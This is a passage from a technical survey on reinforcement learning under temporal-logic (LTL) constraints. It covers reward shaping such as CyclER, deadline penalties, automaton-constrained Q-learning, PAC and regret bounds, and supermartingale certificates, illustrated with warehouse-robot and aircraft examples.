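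Eleven samples would miss an outcome of probability 0.1 almost a third of the time, so the low number reflects an easy game and can't replace the bound. Both tasks also require the agent to reach something only once, and Pacman runs lasted at most 100 steps, so these experiments don't test the endless routines that most of the theory is about.

### Adding the rule to the reward

These planners work through a finite list of states. For continuous robots, *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* instead trains a neural network to maximise

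R + λV,

where R is the ordinary discounted reward and V is the value of the rule under eventual discounting, which discounts only at accepting visits. Here λ sets the weight on the rule.

A theorem in the paper gives a λ that is large enough. Suppose every policy that fails to reach the highest V falls short of it by more than some ε > 0. If rewards per step lie between R_min and R_max, any

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

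makes the policy that maximises R + λV also maximise V. The proof compares the two worst cases. Ignoring the rule can gain at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in ordinary reward, and it loses more than λε. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.5, any λ above 100 is enough.

The assumed gap ε always exists if there are finitely many policies, but it disappears in the two-action example once the agent can randomise. With α = 0.9 and a discount of 0.99 per accepting visit, action A has V = 100 and action B has V = 90. (CyclER's version of the discount multiplies both values by 0.99.) A policy that chooses B with probability q has V = 100 − 10q, which approaches 100 as q approaches 0, so there is no positive gap and the theorem does not apply.

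Its conclusion can still hold. If B earns D more ordinary reward than A, then choosing B with probability q changes R + λV by q(D − 10λ). For any λ above D/10, the best choice is q = 0, as it would be if the agent could only choose A or B with certainty. Policies with nearly the best V don't change this result, because they also gain very little reward over A.

There can also be a gap but no best policy. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it stays at its bench and leaves for the charger with probability q per step. Every q above 0 satisfies G F charger with probability 1 and gives the highest V, while q = 0 gives V = 0, so the gap is large. But R keeps rising as q shrinks, so for a large λ the sum R + λV has no maximum. The difficulty here comes from the reward, since almost every policy attains the highest V. The paper discusses a different case, where no policy attains it.

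A fixed λ also can't express a threshold such as "satisfy the rule with probability at least 0.9". In the two-hall example, the right answer was to cross with probability 0.2. With the true probabilities in place of R and V, a robot that crosses with probability x scores 0.5x + λ(1 − 0.5x). The score is highest at x = 1 if λ is below 1 and at x = 0 if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every x gives the same score, so no λ makes 0.2 the unique best choice.

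### What CyclER learned

V gives reward so rarely that the network may learn to collect ordinary reward and ignore the rule. CyclER therefore rewards progress towards the next accepting visit, and it picks the route with the highest reward only when the agent reaches an accepting state or the episode ends. It rewards each transition only once between accepting visits, because otherwise an agent could collect reward forever by circling through part of a route without finishing the task.

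Some automata have few transitions, so even these rewards can be rare. A second version of CyclER also rewards the agent for getting closer to the next place on its route and penalizes it for moving away. This version needs a distance measure for every label in the formula.

The experiments used three continuous domains. In FlatWorld, a point on a plane had to keep visiting red, green and yellow regions and avoid a blue one, and it earned rewards in small bonus regions. In Zones, a simulated robot had to keep visiting four coloured areas, with small penalties for entering hazards. In Buttons, it had to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and could collect bonuses on the way. The two robot domains used the distance version. The table gives the average number of accepting visits and the average ordinary reward over five training seeds:

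| Training | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER, rule and reward | 2.0 visits, reward 45.3 | 1.8 visits, reward −27.8 | 2.6 visits, reward 30.4 |
| Counterfactual replay, rule and reward | 0 visits, reward 103.4 | 0 visits, reward −3.8 | 0 visits, reward 118.8 |
| Counterfactual replay, rule only | 0.8 visits, reward 30.8 | 0 visits, reward −2.7 | 0.6 visits, reward 13.2 |

When trained on both signals, counterfactual replay earned more than CyclER, but only by ignoring the rule. Two other methods that turn distances into rewards also made no accepting visits in either robot domain, so access to distances alone does not explain CyclER's results. In FlatWorld, a CyclER policy trained on the rule alone made 2.2 visits and earned 27.4, so adding the ordinary reward raised earnings considerably, with few visits lost.

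Since nobody knows ε for a neural network, the experimenters tuned λ by trial and error. In FlatWorld, policies made no visits with λ = 100 or 200, and averaged about 2.0 with λ = 300 and 2.1 with λ = 400. Their ordinary reward fell from 69.6 at λ = 200 to 37.2 at λ = 300 and 34.3 at λ = 400. The main comparison also used λ = 400 but had a reward of 45.3, so differences of about ten points in this domain may mean little. An average of two visits shows that the agent can repeat the task, but not that it would do so forever.

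### Penalising an unmet duty

Zeitler and colleagues require the rule to hold with probability 1 and turn it into a penalty with a deadline. For a reachability rule, the agent is penalized if it hasn't reached its target when the episode ends. For a recurrence rule, they add a random success exit, which works much like the goal sink. After a certain step, each visit to an accepting state has a small probability ξ of permanently exempting the agent from the penalty. An agent that keeps returning will almost certainly be exempt by the deadline, while one that stops returning may be penalized.

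Their theorem guarantees that, for every ε, the parameters can be chosen so that the best policy in the penalised problem earns within ε of the supremum. It covers policies that may count their first k steps but must afterwards choose actions from the current product state alone. Without this restriction, an agent that could tell when it was free of the penalty would act to satisfy the constraint only until then.

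For the proof to work, a policy that breaks the rule must have some minimum probability of incurring the penalty at the deadline, and the penalty must be large enough that the expected penalty outweighs all possible reward. The deadline must then be so late that policies that obey the rule are rarely penalized.

These requirements can make the penalty absurdly large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and a policy that breaks the rule has at least a 0.01 chance of being penalized. No policy can earn more than 10 in discounted reward, so a discounted penalty of 1,100 is enough, since it lowers a rule-breaking policy's expected return by at least 11. For a policy that obeys the rule to lose less than 0.05 in expectation, its chance of being penalized must be below about 0.000045. If it has a 0.05 chance of escaping the penalty in every five steps, reaching that probability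 takes 195 rounds, or 975 steps. Adding k = 51 steps for earning reward first puts the deadline at step 1,026. Discounting shrinks a penalty at that step by a factor of about 10⁴⁷, so the actual penalty has to be around 10⁵⁰.

For the experiments, Zeitler and colleagues used a much simpler penalty of r_max/((1 − γ)γᵀ), where T is the maximum length of an episode and r_max is the largest reward per step. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.995 and T = 400, this is about 1,485. Discounted from the last step, it is 200, which is more than the 173 an agent could earn in the whole episode, so a policy that always fails is never worthwhile. But a policy that fails in 5% of episodes loses only about 10 on average, and it still gains overall if taking that risk lets it earn reward on 6% more of its steps. The penalty therefore discourages failure but doesn't guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint with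 probability 1.

### Aircraft and satellites

In the aircraft tasks, an agent follows a leader by switching between an experimental controller, which earns 1 per step, and a safe one, which earns 0. In the first task, the agent must reach a region near the leader without coming too close. The second task adds two obstacles. In the third, two aircraft must each keep entering the same region, but entering together would violate the separation rule, so they have to take turns. Once both have entered, the episode ends in success with a fixed probability. Otherwise, both must enter again.

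Zeitler and colleagues compared four methods. The baseline was PPO with a penalty for safety only. PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, also trained with the full penalty. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) received the unchanged reward and treated violations as a separate cost. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of successful episodes and the second is the reward as a percentage of the maximum:

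| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, safety penalty only | 2 / 78.4 | 20 / 94.3 | 0 / 99.2 |
| PPO, full penalty | 100 / 53.1 | 100 / 89.2 | 100 / 59.4 |
| SAC, full penalty | 100 / 48.7 | 100 / 92.8 | 0 / 100 |
| CPO | 100 / 40.5 | 0 / 24.3 | 12 / 22.6 |

Only PPO with the full penalty succeeded at all three. In the two-aircraft task, SAC never sent either aircraft to the region and used the experimental controller throughout. CPO sent both in, succeeding 12% of the time and breaking the safety rule the rest of the time.

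The comparison with CPO was unequal because CPO trained for about 2 million steps and the other methods for about 8 million. CPO got fewer steps because each one took more computation. Zeitler and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that CPO had stopped changing in two of the tasks and that its reward had stopped rising in the third. CPO's settings may also have made the constraint ineffective. A violation had a cost of 1, and the limit on cost was also 1. If an episode can incur that cost only once, its expected cost can never exceed the limit, and the constraint has no effect.

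The 100% scores may also be inflated, because for every method except the baseline, Zeitler and colleagues picked the policy with the highest success rate during training, which favours lucky results. Success in the two-aircraft task means reaching the random exit within an episode of at most 400 steps. The agents could see how much time had passed, so the test doesn't show that they would still take turns after step 400.

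In the last experiment, a satellite had to move to a new orbit with as little thrust as possible. Its policy could choose any amount of thrust and would almost never find the orbit by chance, so the penalty for missing it grew with the remaining distance. The best policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum, or 37% more when another satellite was in the way. The harder version should not take less energy, and Zeitler and colleagues attribute the result to large variation between training runs. They suggest that the distance penalty may have been so large compared with the penalty for using thrust that saving fuel had little effect on what the policy learned.

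### Separating goals from safety

Other work makes safety the constraint and uses the liveness part as the reward. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) handles the recurrence class, which contains the rules that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. This class excludes F G charger.

Their method derives both parts from the automaton. Like Alpern and Schneider's construction, it first finds the states from which no accepting state is reachable. In every other state, the current safety condition is to avoid transitions into those dead ends, and the remaining transitions show which places the agent can visit to make progress. For the warehouse rule, the condition is "stay off the stairs" and the goal is the charger. The condition can change during a task, so a rule such as "avoid the zone until you have reached the first goal" stops restricting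 the agent once it reaches that goal.

The agent receives its current goals as part of its input, so it can learn with hindsight experience replay. If it sets out for the charger and ends up at the dock, the algorithm also stores the attempt as if the dock had been the goal. The agent can therefore learn how to reach places from failed attempts, long before it completes the whole task.

For safety, the agent learns to predict the minimum of a safety value over the rest of the run instead of a sum of costs. The safety value is positive while the condition holds and negative when it fails. The agent discards actions whose predicted minimum is not above 0 and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

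The cut-off at 0 is exact when actions have certain outcomes, because a single negative moment makes the minimum negative. When outcomes are uncertain, the estimate is an average of the minimum over possible outcomes. Suppose the safety value is 1 off the stairs and −1 on them, and the robot crosses the risky landing once and then avoids it. The expected minimum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is above 0, so the agent would accept a 10% risk of a fall. Manganaris and colleagues write that their final policy never violates the safety condition if that is possible, but an average above 0 does not ensure this.

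The reward is also flawed, because the agent earns 1 for each step in an accepting state, with ordinary discounting, and so would choose action B in the two-action example. The safety condition doesn't prevent this, because the trap is in the environment and the automaton could still accept after any finite run.

Manganaris and colleagues tested five rules on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. They compared their method with the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each goal and penalises unsafe steps, and with a reward machine that ends the episode at a violation. Each method trained for 5 million steps, although the options framework had that many for each of its policies. These are the success rates in percent, in the order point mass, quadcopter, four-legged robot:

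| Rule | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| two goals in order | 84, 100, 99 | 99, 99, 91 | 0, 0, 1 |
| two goals in any order | 99, 93, 99 | 100, 93, 76 | 61, 0, 3 |
| one goal, always avoid a zone | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 9 | 4, 3, 4 |
| avoid a zone until the first goal, then reach a second | 60, 98, 88 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| alternate between two goals forever, always avoid a zone | 63, 83, 78 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

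Its advantage over logical options comes almost entirely from the rules with a zone to avoid. Only the last row has a recurrence condition, and a run there counted as a success if it stayed safe for 1,000 steps and completed at least one round.

Success fell when either new component was removed or replaced. Without hindsight replay, average success on the first four rules fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. On the rules with a zone to avoid, replacing the worst-moment estimate with an ordinary discounted sum of costs lowered success from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four cost limits Manganaris and colleagues tried.

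They also trained a policy to move a robot arm to three places in turn inside a storage cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then ran it on a real arm in a matching cabinet. The agent still plans only for its current goals, so it may reach the first goal in a way that makes the next one harder.

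## What can be guaranteed from a finite amount of data?

Voloshin and colleagues' simulator-based planner can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many samples only because the designer supplies a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Without some extra information of this kind, no learner can guarantee this for a liveness rule, or even for a safety rule such as "never enter the stairwell".

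Yang and colleagues prove this for LTL in general. They call a formula PAC-learnable if a single algorithm can, in every finite MDP and for any ε and δ, return a policy within ε of the best satisfaction probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They show that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "File the report within 50 steps" is finitary, but none of the robot's five rules from the first section is.

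### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two environments that differ only in a rare event. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby and pulls one of two levers at every step. In building 1, each pull of the left lever takes the robot to the dock with probability p, and each pull of the right lever drops it into the stairwell with probability p. Otherwise it stays in the lobby. In building 2, the levers are swapped. The robot can never leave the dock or the stairwell, and its rule is F dock (eventually reach the dock).

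Pulling the correct lever until it works satisfies the rule with probability 1. Every policy ends at the dock or in the stairwell with probability 1, and a pull that leads to the dock in one building leads to the stairwell in the other. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of optimal in both buildings.

After N pulls, the learner has seen nothing happen with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case its data look the same in both buildings, so in at least one of them it returns a good policy with probability at most 1/2. It fails there with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and keeping this below δ requires

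N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 pulls if p = 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. But the learner doesn't know p, and the definition doesn't allow N to depend on it. Whatever N the designer fixes in advance, some pair of buildings needs a larger one. Even a bound that grew exponentially with the number of states would fail, and so would a learner with a simulator that can start the robot anywhere.

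The rule G ¬stairs fails in the same two buildings, because a robot that never falls reaches the dock with probability 1. A fall is visible immediately, but if p is tiny the learner will probably see none, and a robot that pulls the dangerous lever forever is certain to fall. A bad prefix lets the designer penalize a violation but gives the learner no information about one that hasn't happened yet.

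A fixed horizon removes the difficulty. Over 500 pulls, a risk of one in a million adds up to at most 0.0005, so a learner that misses it loses almost nothing. For finitary rules, Yang and colleagues obtain a bound of order

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

steps, where S and A are the numbers of product states and actions. No transition probability appears in it. (S counts the automaton's states too, so it can be very large.)

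To extend the lower bound to every other formula, they show that any rule without a fixed horizon has one of two kinds of run. Either some run satisfies the rule but, after any number of steps, could still have continued in a way that violates it, or some run violates the rule but could always still have continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, a robot that stays on its charger forever satisfies G F charger, but at any step it could leave and never return. Labelling the lobby and the dock as chargers, and the stairwell as an ordinary place, turns the two-lever problem into a problem about G F charger. Alur and colleagues independently proved that at least one safety rule is not PAC-learnable.

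### Existing algorithms in the two buildings

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 existing algorithms, which combined five reward schemes, including the goal sink and the two discount factors, with three learning methods. The first task was the two-lever problem with the rule F dock, and the second was a grid with sticky cells and traps. In the first task, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

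For each p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. The paper describes this growth in the number of samples as exponential. Since p fell by a constant factor from one setting to the next, growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential. A designer who doesn't know p can't tell what success rate to expect after a given amount of training.

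The theorem also applies to some of the surrogates from earlier sections. Yang and colleagues conjectured that these surrogates are PAC-learnable once their parameters are fixed. This holds for schemes that discount every step, such as two discount factors below 1, because rewards in the distant future then hardly count. But it fails for the goal sink and for eventual discounting if the steps between accepting visits are not discounted. When the dock is an accepting state where the robot stays forever, the correct lever has a normalised value of 1 and the wrong one 0, however small p is, so the lower bound applies to the surrogate as well.

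### Knowing the smallest probability

If a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities is known, pulling a lever enough times without a fall rules out that it is dangerous. Voloshin and colleagues' planner uses such a bound, as does a method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger. According to Yang and colleagues, the latter runs for a chosen time and returns a policy and the best ε it can guarantee, which may be as bad as 1.

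Anyone who writes a simulator can read the smallest transition probability from its code. For a real warehouse, the bound has to cover every transition in the model, including faults that nobody has thought of. If a fault is less likely than the bound allows, the guarantee no longer holds, and the data may not reveal this. The bound also depends on the length of a time step. A door that opens with probability 0.1 per minute opens with probability of about 0.0018 per second.

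### Knowing how long a run takes to repeat itself

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead require a time, the ε-recurrence time T. For a given policy, this is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states it will never leave and has visited each state in that set at least twice. They take the largest T over all deterministic stationary policies.

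A run of length T therefore shows how the run would behave if it continued forever, with error probability at most ε. This is enough to evaluate one fixed policy. With ε = 0.05, about 600 such runs give the policy's satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

To find a good policy, the algorithm keeps a model of the product MDP and assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times in a state guarantees success. The policy that looks best in this model therefore steers the robot toward these actions. The robot follows it for T steps, restarts and updates the model. Learning stops when following the policy for T steps can no longer lead to an action tried fewer than k times.

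With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best. Perez and colleagues also bound the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε from the best. That bound is of order

S³AT³/ε⁴

and holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The algorithm needs only ordinary runs from the starting state, not a simulator.

In one test, an agent on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula sets k, the number of times each action is tried in each state, at about 71 million. This guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best. Learning took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw no run end with a suboptimal policy. They suspect that the formula makes k larger than necessary, and in a second test, on a chain of eight states, a small k was usually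 enough.

T is no easier to know than the smallest probability p_min, and converting one into the other costs a great deal. Perez and colleagues prove that

T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_minˢ), where the exponent is the number of states S.

If p_min is set to 0.2, the chance that a move on the grid fails, the limit rises from 19 steps to about 22 billion steps. The sample bound grows by the cube of the ratio between these limits.

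### Choosing how long to wait

In *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) replace the unknown quantity with one the user chooses. They consider only rules of the form "eventually reach a target". A policy's expected conditional distance is the expected number of steps to the target, counting runs that never arrive as 0. If τ is the arrival step, this is E[τ · 1(success)], the same quantity that limited the error of discounting "eventually".

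The user picks a limit ℓ, and the algorithm looks for a policy within ε of the best among those whose expected conditional distance is at most ℓ. It succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ in every finite environment. The expected number of samples is of order

S⁶Aℓ³/ε⁶

before logarithms. With 10 states, 2 actions, ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 2 × 10¹⁸, so the result matters for what is possible in principle and not as a practical budget.

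The guarantee holds everywhere because it is weaker. If the correct lever works once in a million pulls, always pulling it has an expected distance of a million steps, so a limit of ℓ = 1,000 excludes that policy. The best policy within the limit pulls the correct lever for about 45,000 steps and then switches to the other one. It reaches the dock only about 4% of the time, so if ε is 0.05, even a policy that never reaches the dock meets the guarantee.

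In effect, ℓ is a soft deadline. By Markov's inequality, a permitted policy reaches the target after step 4ℓ/ε with probability at most ε/4, so the algorithm can ignore later arrivals. The guarantee covers all policies if ℓ is at least the expected distance of some optimal policy, but the user can't check this condition without knowing the environment. The required ℓ may also be very large. Svoboda and colleagues describe a chain of S states in which it is at least p^(−(S−1)), where p is the smallest transition probability. With p = 0.1 and seven states, ℓ must be at least a million.

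They prove that some dependence on this distance is unavoidable. In their example, the agent needs about ℓ steps to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a trap. Until it gets there, it can only guess which is which. This gives a lower bound proportional to ℓ, far below the ℓ³ their algorithm needs.

### A threshold on a recurrence rule

None of these algorithms handles a constraint such as "keep charging forever with probability at least 0.9". In the later version of their paper, Wagner and colleagues do this for two recurrence rules. The learner maximises the probability of one, the objective, while satisfying the other, the constraint, with probability at least q. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

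1/p + B/ε²

samples of each action in each state.

B is an upper limit on the transient time introduced earlier, the longest expected time before a run settles into the states it will keep visiting. The other quantity, p, is a lower bound on the probability of every possible internal transition. A transition is internal if it starts and ends in the same maximal end component and uses an action that can never leave that component. The learner has a simulator and proceeds as follows:

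1. Sample every action in every state N times and record which transitions occur.
2. Treat all other transitions as impossible, find the maximal end components, and build the collapsed MDP, in which each component is a single state.
3. Reuse the samples of actions that can leave a component, replacing each sampled next state with the component that contains it.
4. Solve the collapsed problem as a constrained average-reward problem, with an existing algorithm by Wei, Li and Yang.
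5. Turn the resulting mixture of policies back into a mixture for the original MDP.

The second step can go wrong in two ways. If the samples miss a transition inside a real component, the component may appear disconnected. The probability of missing any given internal transition is at most e^(−Np). If the samples miss a transition out of a set of states, that set may look like a component even though the robot will eventually leave it.

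Exits can have probabilities much lower than p, but then some policy takes a very long time to settle, which makes B large. Wagner and colleagues show that the learner can identify the components by observing a limited list of exits, each with probability at least 1/B. Once it has identified them correctly, it only has to estimate where the exits lead, which accounts for the term B/ε².

The original warehouse shows the scale. Its product has seven states and 13 state-action pairs. The smallest internal probability is 0.1, for a robot that has already fallen and takes the shortcut again. The slowest policy to settle takes the shortcut until it falls, then goes to the charger and stays there. Starting from the dock, this takes 22 steps on average. For ε = 0.05, the bound is

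1/0.1 + 22/0.05² = 10 + 8,800 = 8,810

samples per pair, or about 115,000 in total. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so a designer can't use this as an exact budget. For comparison, Wagner and colleagues restate Voloshin and colleagues' bound for a single recurrence rule as 1/p_min + S²B/ε⁴, which is about 170 million per pair here.

Rare events can make either term very large. If the smallest internal probability were one in 100,000, 1/p would rise to 100,000. If the shortcut instead caused a fall only once in a million trips, B would be about 2 million and B/ε² about 800 million. B covers every deterministic stationary policy, including those nobody would deploy, so a designer can't assume B is small just because sensible policies settle quickly.

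### A constraint missed by ε

The returned policy may fall short of both the constraint and the optimum by up to ε. Wagner and colleagues guarantee that it satisfies the constraint with probability at least q − ε, where q is the required probability, and that its objective value is within ε of the best achievable by policies that meet q in full. They assume that at least one such policy exists.

In the two-hall example, crossing breaks the robot half the time, and the constraint requires the robot to keep charging forever with probability at least 0.9. With ε = 0.05, the learner may return a policy that crosses with probability 0.3 and keeps charging with probability only 0.85.

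A designer can compensate by raising the threshold to 0.95. The best permitted policy then crosses with probability 0.1 and satisfies the objective with probability 0.05. But the learner may also fall short of this optimum by 0.05, so a robot that never crosses would meet the guarantee. With ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.91, the learned policy satisfies the objective with probability at least 0.08, but the second term requires 25 times as many samples. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, the designer cannot raise the threshold. Wagner and colleagues leave exact satisfaction of the constraint to future work.

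### Why 1/p cannot be avoided

The term 1/p does not depend on ε, so even a rough answer requires that many samples. Wagner and colleagues show that this term is unavoidable, using an example with a single recurrence rule and no constraint.

Suppose a robot must visit chargers infinitely often. It can take a lift, which leads with probability 0.5 to a charger where it can stay forever, and otherwise to a locked room. Or it can drive to a second charger, which it must leave after one step for a waiting room. Pressing a button there returns it to the second charger with probability β; otherwise, it stays in the waiting room.

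If β is 0, the robot visits the second charger only once, so the lift is better and satisfies the rule with probability 0.5. If β is positive, however small, pressing the button forever satisfies the rule with probability 1. Every policy settles within two steps on average either way, so knowing B does not help distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the learner has never seen the button work, and its policy takes the lift with probability x. This policy falls short of the best policy by 0.5(1 − x) if β is 0, and by at least 0.5x if β is positive. These shortfalls add up to at least 0.5, so the policy falls short by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. The learner has to press the button until it works or has failed often enough to rule out every β of at least p, which takes about 1/p presses.

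Wagner and colleagues combine many copies of this example to prove that any algorithm that comes within 1/8 of the best with probability at least 3/4 needs on the order of 1/p samples per state-action pair in some environment. Together with a separate lower bound of order B/ε² for reachability, this shows that their algorithm is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. The corresponding bounds for average rewards contain no 1/p term.

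### Counting the failures during learning

A PAC guarantee for the final policy puts no limit on how badly the robot does before it has finished learning. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the regret, which adds up the losses along the way. Learning takes place in K episodes that all start from the same state, and

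R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K),

where v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k. With high probability, their algorithm keeps R(K) of order √K, so the average loss per episode goes to 0. If R(K) were 10√K, for example, the average loss would be 0.1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.01 after a million.

The core algorithm handles rules of the form "reach the goal and avoid the bad states until then". Before each episode, it computes a range of plausible values for every transition probability and picks the policy that would do best if the most favourable values were true. Each episode has its own deadline, and the robot stops following the policy by then. Majumdar and colleagues choose the deadlines so that episodes rarely overrun them and those that finish in time add little regret.

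For other LTL rules, they first learn which transitions are possible and then reduce the rule to one of this form. Learning the possible transitions again requires a known lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. The learner needs restarts but no simulator. On a grid, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' algorithm.

K counts episodes, not steps. In the two-lever building, the learner needs about 1/p pulls to tell the levers apart, whether they happen in one long episode or many short ones. Each v_k is the probability that the policy would satisfy the rule if the robot followed it forever, but the robot stops at the deadline, so low regret doesn't mean that the robot reached its goal in most of the episodes it ran.

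Low regret also does not mean that learning settles. A learner that used a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a perfect one in all the others, would have regret of at most √K but never stop failing. A designer who wants a single policy can pick one of the K policies at random, which gives an expected loss of R(K)/K.

### When nothing is known in advance

If the designer can't supply bounds, the learner can still converge to the optimum. Wagner and colleagues rerun their algorithm on ever more data. With N samples per state-action pair, they use N^(1/4) as the guess for B and set ε to N^(−1/4). The guess eventually exceeds the true B. From then on, the argument for Le and colleagues' sequence of discounted problems applies, so both the loss in the objective and the violation of the constraint go to 0 with probability 1.

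In the warehouse, the guess reaches 22 after about 234,000 samples per pair. If B were 1,000, this would take a trillion samples per pair. The learner can't detect when the guess is large enough, so it can never determine how good its current policy is.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) also aims for optimality in the limit for "eventually" rules. Its method builds on PAC algorithms that need parameters such as the minimum transition probability, but it replaces the known values with guesses that the learner refines step by step.

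The bounds in the table omit constants and logarithms. "Per pair" means for each action in each state.

| Source | Assumption or choice | Access | Guarantee | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | first H steps decide the rule | runs with restarts | PAC | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε steps |
| Voloshin and colleagues, one recurrence rule | known p_min | simulator | PAC | 1/p_min + S²B/ε⁴ per pair |
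| Perez and colleagues | known recurrence time T | runs with restarts | PAC | S³AT³/ε⁴ steps |
| Svoboda and colleagues, "eventually" rules | chosen limit ℓ | runs with restarts | PAC, compared only with policies within the limit | S⁶Aℓ³/ε⁶ steps |
| Wagner and colleagues, two recurrence rules | known p and B; some policy meets the constraint | simulator | PAC; may miss the constraint by ε | 1/p + B/ε² per pair |
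| Majumdar and colleagues | known p_min | runs with restarts | regret | √K over K episodes |
| Wagner and colleagues, repeated runs | some policy meets the constraint | simulator | convergence in the limit | none |

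## Can liveness be checked or enforced after training?

If the environment is finite and its transition probabilities are known, a designer can calculate exactly how likely a trained policy is to satisfy its rule. Fixing the policy removes every choice from the product MDP and leaves a Markov chain, where the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. If the policy has memory, each state of the chain also includes the memory's contents.

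A run of a finite Markov chain enters a recurrent class with probability 1, meaning a set of states that the run can never leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. The run therefore satisfies a Büchi condition exactly when its class contains an accepting state. As Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) note in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, standard tools find these classes with graph algorithms and then solve linear equations for the probability of reaching one that contains an accepting state.

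Suppose the warehouse robot must satisfy G F charger ∧ G ¬stairs. On its first trip, it flips a fair coin at each step in the aisle to choose between the corridor and the shortcut. After that trip it uses only the corridor, and it returns to the charger after every visit to the dock. The chain has two recurrent classes, both of them loops through the charger, the aisle and the dock. One is for a robot with a clean record and contains the accepting state (charger, 1). The other is for a robot that has fallen. While the robot is in the aisle on its first trip, its probability h of ending up in the clean loop satisfies

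h = 0.5 · (0.5 + 0.5h) + 0.5 · 0.9,

so h = 0.7/0.75 ≈ 0.93.

The same check detects noncompliant policies that look compliant for a long time. Suppose that at each step in the aisle, another robot heads for the charger with probability 0.01, takes the shortcut with probability 0.001 and otherwise takes the corridor. It visits the charger about 100 times on average before its first fall. But the only recurrent class is the four states of a fallen robot, so the satisfaction probability is 0.

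The automaton should be deterministic for this check. With an LDBA, the policy also has to choose the jumps, and Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues point out in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) that bad choices lower the calculated probability. The result is therefore only a lower bound on the true probability. For example, a robot that parks on its charger forever satisfies F G charger, but the calculation gives 0 if its policy never jumps.

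### What test runs show

Without a model, a tester can only watch the robot. Voloshin and colleagues note that a finite part of a run gives evidence about whether the run satisfies its rule, but no proof. In a 1,000-step test, the robot that occasionally takes the shortcut visits its charger six or seven times on average and has about a 94% chance of not falling.

More tests don't remove the problem. If 300 runs of 1,000 steps all go well, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs fail, but learns nothing certain about later steps. A known limit on the recurrence time, which Perez and colleagues' learning algorithm also needs, would solve this problem.

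Evaluations of learned policies on endless tasks, such as those of CyclER, DeepLTL and Manganaris and colleagues' method, mostly count accepting visits or successes within a fixed number of steps.

### Certificates for infinite state spaces

A robot with a continuous position has infinitely many states, so nobody can list its recurrent classes. A designer can instead look for a certificate, a function V that gives every product state a number and whose properties prove that the rule holds. For a Büchi condition, Henzinger and colleagues start from three requirements by Chakarov and colleagues:

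- V is never negative.
- From every non-accepting state, V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 on average in the next step.
- From every accepting state, V rises by at most some fixed M on average.

A supermartingale certificate is a function that must meet certain conditions throughout an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the system never leaves. It is named after the supermartingale, a random process that never rises on average.

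From a state with value V, the expected number of steps to the next accepting visit is at most V/ε, because a longer expected wait would push V below zero on average. V is still finite after that visit, so the same argument applies again, and the run visits accepting states infinitely often with probability 1.

Suppose a robot leaves its charger at once. At each step in the aisle, it either returns to the charger or tries the corridor, with equal probability. Let V be 0 at the charger, 2.5 in the aisle and 3.5 at the dock. From the dock, V falls by 1. From the aisle, its average next value is 0.5 · 0 + 0.25 · 3.5 + 0.25 · 2.5 = 1.5, so it falls by 1 on average. From the charger, it rises by 2.5. The three requirements therefore hold with ε = 1 and M = 2.5.

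If this robot ever took the shortcut, the invariant would have to include the four states in which the robot has fallen. None of them is accepting, so no certificate could exist, because V would have to decrease forever without becoming negative.

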